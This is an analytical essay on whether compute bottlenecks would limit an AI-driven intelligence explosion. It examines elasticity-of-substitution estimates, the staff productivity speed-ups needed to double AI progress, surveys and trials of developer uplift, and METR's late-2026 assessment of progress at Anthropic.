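If AI tools let a company do ten times as much thinking with the same chips, most of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested. Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better researchers would waste less compute, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow because later ideas take more experiments to find.

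### The elasticity of substitution

How low the ceiling is depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour and E experiment compute, both starting at 1, and let α be the weight of compute. Research effort is then

F = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

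At σ = 1 the formula becomes E^α × L^(1−α). We can also infer σ from a company's purchases, because a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ% when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

Suppose labour rises tenfold, experiment compute stays fixed and the weights are equal. At σ = 1, research effort rises by a factor of √10, or 3.2. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8. Even unlimited labour would only double effort in this case, just as making half of a job infinitely fast doubles its overall speed under Amdahl's law. As σ approaches zero, effort depends only on the scarcer input, so the extra labour adds nothing.

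| σ | Labour up 10 times | Labour up 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

These figures are speed-ups in research, assuming that extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and they hold only until ideas become harder to find. Overall progress speeds up less, because better algorithms supply only part of it. In the earlier effective-compute example, where they supplied a little over a third of the growth, a tenfold rise in labour makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 1.8 times at σ = 1.

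Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. If a company spends its money well, the weight of each input equals its share of the research budget. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at 59% to 75%. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in labour gives a 1.4-fold gain, compared with 1.8-fold under equal weights, and unlimited labour gives a 1.5-fold gain.

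When AI agents do the research, compute's share of the cost can be even higher. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents ran their own experiments on improving trained models. The campaign cost about $11,800. Only 9% went to running the agents, and the rest went to the GPUs for their experiments. The agents spent most of their time waiting for jobs to finish, while GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. With those cost shares as weights, ten times as much agent labour would make the research 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast for σ between 0.5 and 1. But one campaign can't show what mix of agents and GPUs would have been best.

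AIs that do research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a company takes a tenth of its experiment compute to run the AIs that multiply its labour by ten, the speed-up at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.8 to 1.65. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the best division of chips between AI labour and experiments to future research.

### What σ means for an explosion

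The condition for AI to keep accelerating its own development depends on σ. When AI supplies all the labour and σ is above 1, r > 1 is enough. At σ = 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. Below σ = 1, research effort can't rise past the ceiling, so growth eventually slows unless ideas become easier to find as research advances.

Ho and Whitfill adjusted their own estimates of r for this constraint. With two-thirds of the weight on compute and σ equal to 1, they divided every estimate by three. Their central estimates fell from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, both too low for an explosion on fixed hardware. At σ = 1, the initial speed-up has no ceiling, but it would still fade.

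### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could see how much companies increased compute per employee in response.

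The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Thinking and compute would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not cap the gain from more AI researchers.

But researchers may need experiments that resemble the models they are trying to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured experiment compute in units of the company's largest training runs. If those runs become 100 times as large, the company needs 100 times the compute to run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Using this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking is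 useless without extra experiments.

Both results come from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Compute was getting cheaper, so companies appear to have been replacing labour with it. But the cost of near-frontier experiments was rising faster than wages, so the growing share could also mean that companies were paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

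We can't tell from the data which picture is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute in most years, so they took a reported ratio of one dollar on research compute to three on training at OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio would change their estimate of σ only if the true ratio varied. The assumption weakens the near-frontier estimate most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

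The higher estimate also falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. A σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling is above 300. The near-frontier estimate stays close to zero or below in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The experiment nobody has published

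Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company could measure σ by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress, but they note that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

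Doubling an input would reveal little about σ, though. At equal weights, twice the researchers would make research 1.41 times as fast if σ = 1 and 1.33 times as fast if σ = 0.5, a difference too small to detect amid the ordinary variation in research. Ten times the researchers would make it 3.2 and 1.8 times as fast, respectively, a difference large enough to detect. AI labour is the practical way to get such an increase, since no company can give some of its teams ten times the staff.

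Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, because random budgets alone would not show whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do. Testing this at full scale takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also treats whether experiments must grow as the decisive question. It reports that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

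In August 2025 Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials. In September 2026 the data that Cunningham and colleagues requested from companies still included such trials.

### Weak links

Many economists expect σ to be below 1 for automation in general. They compare production to a chain, whose strength depends on its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the US economy and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of national output, output would be multiplied by

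[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of output, so doing all of its tasks infinitely well would add only about 2%. Doing tasks worth a third of output, roughly half of what workers earn, infinitely well would add 50%. The result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 0.75, improving those same tasks would more than triple output.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate gradual automation of both production and research. Output per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. Growth still accelerates for at least 75 years, and later becomes explosive unless some tasks are never automated. The numbers are very preliminary, partly because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks each industry had automated. The slow start also partly reflects the assumption that AI will continue past automation and spread like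 earlier machines.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research itself. In his main example, machines, from computers to telescopes, account for about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at their present tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, research would be 2.25 times as fast. This exceeds the 50% gain in Jones and Tonetti's example because a laboratory that no longer needs to spend on machines can hire 1.5 times as many people, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

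Automating more human research tasks raises the maximum speed-up much faster than making AI better at the tasks it already does. If machines were infinitely productive, automating 25% of human research tasks would make research 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to automate about half of the tasks, however good it is at them.

Benjamin Jones expects very large gains in fields that are almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest ones where experiments matter a lot, as in drug development. AI research falls somewhere in between. If an AI company spends two-thirds of its research budget on experiment compute, infinitely capable AI does everything else for free, and the company spends the saved wages on more chips, his equations again give a factor of 2.25.

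Jones's evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes partly from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study looked at how the abilities of team members combine, so it provides little evidence about whether a clever researcher can manage with fewer GPUs. Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly that much faster. This is good evidence that speeding up one task isn't enough, but his own figures show that AI that does most research tasks would be a different case.

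### Does manufacturing tell us about AI research?

Epoch AI once based a similar argument on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson reports a wider range of economic estimates, from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on the two inputs, these imply a ceiling between 2 and 100. He thinks the elasticity is higher in AI research.

Most estimates of σ describe what happens soon after the mix of inputs changes. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit the new mix. AIs that think quickly might reorganise their research within days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could raise it by several orders of magnitude. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model first, an option with no equivalent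 in a washing-machine factory.

These points justify ignoring a precise figure such as 0.7, but they are much weaker support for a σ near 1, since an estimate that doesn't carry over to AI research could be too high as well as too low. Davidson argues for a high σ because a low one would put a low ceiling on how much extra researchers could speed up software progress. He finds it implausible that the ceiling for trillions of superintelligent researchers is below 10 times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. Such researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, but accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling.

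Within that range, Davidson expects compute to matter little while labour is 10 to 1,000 times its present level. The table supports this for a tenfold rise in labour, where the speed-up is 2.8 or 3.2, but not for a thousandfold rise, where it is 10 or 32. He tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without extra hardware.

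Ryan Greenblatt makes a stronger argument from the history of AI. He estimates that over 13 years the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while researchers' labour grew by no more than four. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had mattered equally at the start, labour would now be so scarce that doubling the compute would speed up research by less than 0.01%. If instead they mattered equally today, researchers must have been almost useless at the start. Neither is believable, and companies keep spending more on compute. This makes a low σ for raw compute very unlikely, which agrees with Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. The argument doesn't apply to the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less.

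### Better experiments

Economic estimates of σ measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter. Smarter researchers can choose experiments that reveal more, which has the same effect as having more compute. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times faster.

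*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability in AI models. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run has one H100 chip and up to 40 hours of computing time to make as much progress as possible on one of eight AI research tasks. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts serves as the baseline.

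The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled every three months for leading models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A gain of this kind raises the speed-up even when σ is low, because it adds to the scarce input. If labour rises tenfold and researchers learn 2.3 times as much from each unit of compute, the speed-up at σ = 0.5 is 3.7 instead of 1.8. Even at σ near zero, it is 2.3 instead of 1. This is the only reply to the compute bottleneck that is supported by a direct measurement.

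But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and 40 hours on one chip is far less compute than a frontier experiment uses. The models' final scores, ignoring how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. So the models' speed in reaching an expert's result is improving much faster than their ability to go beyond it.

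AI agents can also do more with the same compute by wasting less of it. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models, working without help, used only 52% of their GPU time for work that the answer needed. Eliminating all the waste would give them about 1.9 times as much useful compute, but only once.

### Cheaper experiments

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the number of experiments it can run also grows 2.5-fold a year. Davidson argues this undermines the objection, because software progress keeps increasing the input that was supposed to stay fixed.

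Better algorithms ease the shortage of computing power for experiments if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability, but not if they need experiments near the size of the largest training run. In that case, better algorithms make both the experimental model and the final model more capable, but they don't reduce the share of a company's chips that the experiment uses, whether that is 1% or more.

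Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of frontier scale. Davidson also argues that if they couldn't, algorithmic progress should have slowed already, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. In 2025, for example, the stock of chips tripled while frontier runs were on trend to grow fivefold, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell by about 40%.

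Yet the apparent steadiness of algorithmic progress may depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. If much of the measured progress came from using a few such inventions at ever larger scale, that progress could have stayed steady while researchers found fewer new ones.

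Greenblatt's example of a company with very slow researchers is harder to reconcile with the near-frontier version. If thinking and large experiments could not replace each other at all, such a company would have no use for more chips, since its staff couldn't keep up with the ones it had. But it could use them to have a program try many designs automatically, or to run every test at full size. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against a near-frontier σ close to zero. The example shows that extra compute can make up for slow thinking, and substitution in this production function works in both directions, but it doesn't show how much thinking a company needs to make up for missing compute.

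The transformer comparison is somewhat encouraging on that point. A researcher with only the smaller budget would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at the larger one by a factor of four, but would still have picked the right design. However, even the larger budget was less than a millionth of the compute of a 10^23 FLOP training run, so the comparison can't show how often small tests miss methods that help only in frontier models.

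## How much faster staff must work for AI progress to double

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff felt about four times as productive with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would with no AI at all. But the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because researchers still needed computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It wrote that doubling progress through faster staff would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold.

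Anthropic did not publish the calculation. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that a real 40-fold labour speed-up would do much more than double progress, and estimated that doubling it takes a speed-up of about 5-fold. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold. A company with a 4-fold labour speed-up is close to that threshold if reaching it takes 5-fold, but far from it if it takes 40-fold.

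### From labour to progress

If staff become L times as fast and experiment compute grows by a factor of C, Greenblatt estimates that

research speed-up = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so staff who are ten times as fast and have ten times the compute do research ten times as fast. Setting C to 1 isolates the contribution of AI. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which don't grow any sooner because staff work faster. Therefore

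progress speed-up = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3.

A labour speed-up of L = 4 makes research 2.14 times as fast and progress 1.76 times as fast, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. For progress to double, research must be 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires a labour speed-up of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. A 40-fold labour speed-up would make progress 5.4 times as fast.

More generally, if algorithms supply a share a of progress and labour has the exponent w,

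labour speed-up needed to double progress = (1 + 1/a)^(1/w).

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the labour exponent. The last column of the table uses Davidson's assumption that algorithms account for only half of AI progress.

| Labour exponent | Progress speed-up at L = 4 (algorithms two-thirds) | L needed to double progress (algorithms two-thirds) | L needed to double progress (algorithms half) |
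|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 | 39 |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 is therefore possible, but only if labour matters much less in research than Greenblatt thinks. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute takes 59% to 75% of research budgets gives the figure some support. If budget shares were the right exponents, labour's exponent would be between 0.25 and 0.41. With two-thirds of progress coming from algorithms, staff would then have to work 9 to 39 times faster to double progress.

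But a budget reflects what a company gains by hiring more people, who partly duplicate one another's work. Making the same people faster is worth more than hiring, so the exponent for speed should be higher than labour's share of the budget. Suppose that doubling the staff is worth as much as making them 1.5 times as fast. The same budgets then imply an exponent of 0.36 to 0.54, and the required speed-up falls to between 5.5 and 13. This makes a required speed-up near 40 unlikely, though it also puts Greenblatt's 5.3 at the optimistic end.

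Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as requiring a labour speed-up of about 8. His own formula, which he describes as a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, would also give 8 if its exponent were 0.44 instead of 0.55. All these figures assume that extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, research could at most double, and no labour speed-up would be enough to double progress.

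### Why the requirement rises over time

In November 2026, Cotra estimated that staff must work about 10 times faster for AI progress to double. Cotra worked backwards from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace, though the company redacted most of the key evidence.

Training compute was not growing any faster, so for AI progress to double, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour speed-up is the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

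The last step allows for diminishing returns. Hiring and chip purchases grow fast enough to offset them at the old pace of progress but not at twice that pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, staff would need to work perhaps 10 times faster, but warns that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

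Greenblatt's formula omits diminishing returns, and adding them closes most of the gap between the two estimates. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that algorithmic efficiency normally doubles every nine months, and that each doubling slows further growth by a factor of 1.41 if effort stays the same. When research goes 2.5 times as fast, six months bring one more doubling than usual. Staff must also make up for the slowdown from that extra doubling, so the required labour speed-up rises from 5.3 to (2.5 × 1.41)^(1/0.55), or 9.9. After a full year it would be almost 19. On these assumptions, a labour speed-up of about 5 is enough to double the pace of progress at first, but a company needs about 10 to maintain that pace six months later.

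Kwa (2026), writing for METR, gives a lower figure because he asks how much faster staff must work to double the speed of research, rather than the speed of overall progress. With Greenblatt's exponent, the answer is 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, doubling the speed of research makes overall progress only 1.67 times as fast. Kwa compares the 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold concerns overall capabilities, so the comparable figure is 5.3.

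Kwa adds that more compute also speeds up research, whether or not AI helps the staff. If a company had eight times as much compute after two years and a labour speed-up of 3.5, its research would be 8^0.45 × 2, or 5.1, times as fast under the formula, before allowing for harder problems. Only the factor of 2 that comes from AI counts towards Anthropic's threshold, so a company could be doing research much faster than before and still be below the threshold.

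### What "four times as productive" can mean

L in these formulas is the labour speed-up, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. It covers everything staff do, including meetings, reading and thinking. Greenblatt lists three other quantities that people might mean when they report a "productivity uplift".

Parallel labour acceleration measures how many times larger the staff would have to be to do the same work without AI. It helps less than a serial speed-up of the same size because people duplicate work. If doubling the staff is equivalent to everyone working 1.5 times as fast, increasing the staff tenfold is equivalent to everyone working only about four times as fast.

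Current work acceleration measures how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The figure can be very large if AI has led people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped.

The share of work that AI does is even harder to convert into a speed-up factor. A company where AI writes 90% of the code doesn't work ten times as fast, since people still have to decide what to build and check the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, so six agent-hours didn't add six hours of an employee's work.

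Anthropic asked staff how productive they were compared with having no AI assistance, and Greenblatt complains that nobody outside the company can tell which of these quantities the answers describe. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that the labour speed-up was 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. In his formula, a labour speed-up of 1.55 makes AI progress 1.18 times as fast. This is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that he had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Had Greenblatt believed that the labour speed-up was 4, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until the milestone he calls "Automated Coder" from four years to about 1.3.

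### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR explains why the current-work figure tends to be too high. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, people do more of them. One can therefore measure the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, or on the tasks they do now. What matters for research is neither of these but the increase in the value of what people produce. Under some simplifying assumptions,

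uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they complete four documents and eight code changes. The original workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new workload takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises 1.41-fold.

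The measures move apart as AI's effect grows. In METR's second example, a code change used to take five hours and now takes one.

| Measure of uplift | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| New tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

The speed-up on old tasks understates the gain because the engineer can shift time towards tasks that AI has made faster. The speed-up on new tasks overstates it because they include work that would not have been worth the time it took without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the gain lies between these two measures if people divide their time in the best way and doubling the amount of every task done doubles the value. The gain can fall outside this range if people misjudge where AI helps.

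Cunningham and Whitfill also show that the new-task measure can overstate value without limit. The worst case is what they call a Cadillac task, which people would never have done without AI but now do a lot because it takes so little time. For example, one of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working application in one attempt. Each app took minutes and would once have taken months, but he had never thought them worth building before, so they can't have been very valuable to him.

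A few such tasks can produce a large self-reported gain. In an example from METR, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't affect. The new-task uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys answer this way. If a reported fourfold gain were really a twofold gain in value, Greenblatt's formula would make progress 1.31 times as fast, rather than 1.76.

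### Trials and surveys

People also misjudge how much time AI saves on a given task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the developers worked 0.84 times as fast and had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

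The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is more useful, though nobody knows whether it is as large for people with more practice and better tools.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

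METR thinks both are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many cases where AI helps most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

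Randomised trials of this kind are becoming harder to run as the effect grows, which leaves surveys as the alternative. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but gave a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 in March 2025 and would be 2.5 in March 2027. In Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of 3 would make progress 1.55 times as fast, while gains of 1.4 to 2 would make it 1.14 to 1.31 times as fast. The choice of question therefore changes the result at least as much as most of the disputes about exponents do.

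Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers. METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents may also have missed fine distinctions between the questions. Because copies duplicate work, respondents should have needed more copies of themselves than months of their own time to replace the AI, but their answers didn't clearly show this. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

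Anthropic's own surveys are less detailed. METR reviewed one that Anthropic used in February 2026 to assess an earlier model, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a larger poll of 130 employees. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower, according to The Decoder.

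*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of Anthropic's staff say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The question was about tasks well suited to AI, so the answers don't measure how much faster staff work overall. If such tasks took up half of someone's week before AI, doing them four times as fast would make that person only 1.6 times as fast overall, assuming the other half of their work took as long as before.

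In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up on these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Eight times as much code

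Records of output avoid the problem of self-reports but have problems of their own. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The Decoder reported that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa asked what labour speed-up the increase implied.

Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that code and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Then

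labour speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

The answer doesn't depend heavily on how well code can replace other work, because the eightfold rise in code output limits the possibilities. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so AI must be making them extremely fast at coding for code output to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough.

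| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of zero, code output could at most double, no matter how fast coding became. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible because researchers would then spend hardly any time coding. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

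The estimate depends much more on the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa set at half for simplicity. At 30% the labour speed-up would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. The estimate also assumes that all code is alike. When Kwa let AI speed up routine code much more than high-stakes code, the speed-up fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Kwa sees three ways the true figure could still be below 2. The first is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Dividing the 8-fold rise in output per person by the central value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which reduces the speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than a factor of about two, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and output per person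 has since risen from 2.5 times its old level to 5.8 and then 8 times.

Researchers may also write code that is barely useful. People at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one quick check. Kwa's model already allows for extra code being worth less. But it assumes that people stop coding once something else would be a better use of their time, and they may keep going because coding with AI can be fun.

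But AI probably helps with other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is a labour speed-up of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he notes that others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of 2.5 would make progress 1.44 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is the most careful inference from Anthropic's published figures, but it depends on a line count, a guess about working time and the assumption that researchers use their time well.

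### Twelve times as fast

By October 2026, self-reported speed-ups had risen again. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with the labour speed-up of about 10 derived from doubled progress. Greenblatt's formula also fits if one takes the polls literally. A labour speed-up of 12 makes progress 2.9 times as fast at first, falling to 2.2 times after half a year at the doubled pace because of diminishing returns.

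The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's 10 is a speed-up in everything researchers do, while poll respondents were asked about their own work and probably answered for the tasks they do now. In METR's survey, people who felt 3 times as fast reported producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same relationship held on a logarithmic scale, a reported 12 would correspond to 2.1 to 4.8 times as much value, and to progress 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast even before diminishing returns. This correction is crude, since few of METR's respondents had tools or jobs like those at Anthropic. But the plausible exponents allow required speed-ups from about 4 to almost 40, so a wide range of poll results would have seemed to fit.

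Extra tasks can still be valuable. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas went untested before AI because coding each one would have taken a day or two. Staff now try many more of them with AI's help. The old-task measure mostly leaves out this gain because nobody ran those experiments before, while the new-task measure counts each one as a day or two saved, whether or not it led to anything. The gain's value depends on how many of the extra experiments produced better algorithms, which neither a poll nor a count of code can show.

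## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of it is due to AI

Polls and code counts measure researchers' work. If progress itself has sped up, models should be improving more each month than they used to. In late 2026, METR looked for such a change at Anthropic, and OpenAI published data that let outsiders do the same for OpenAI. The results, which cover roughly the same year, range from no acceleration to a sevenfold speed-up.

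### METR at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, but saw their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its release, or without ever being released.

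Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them.

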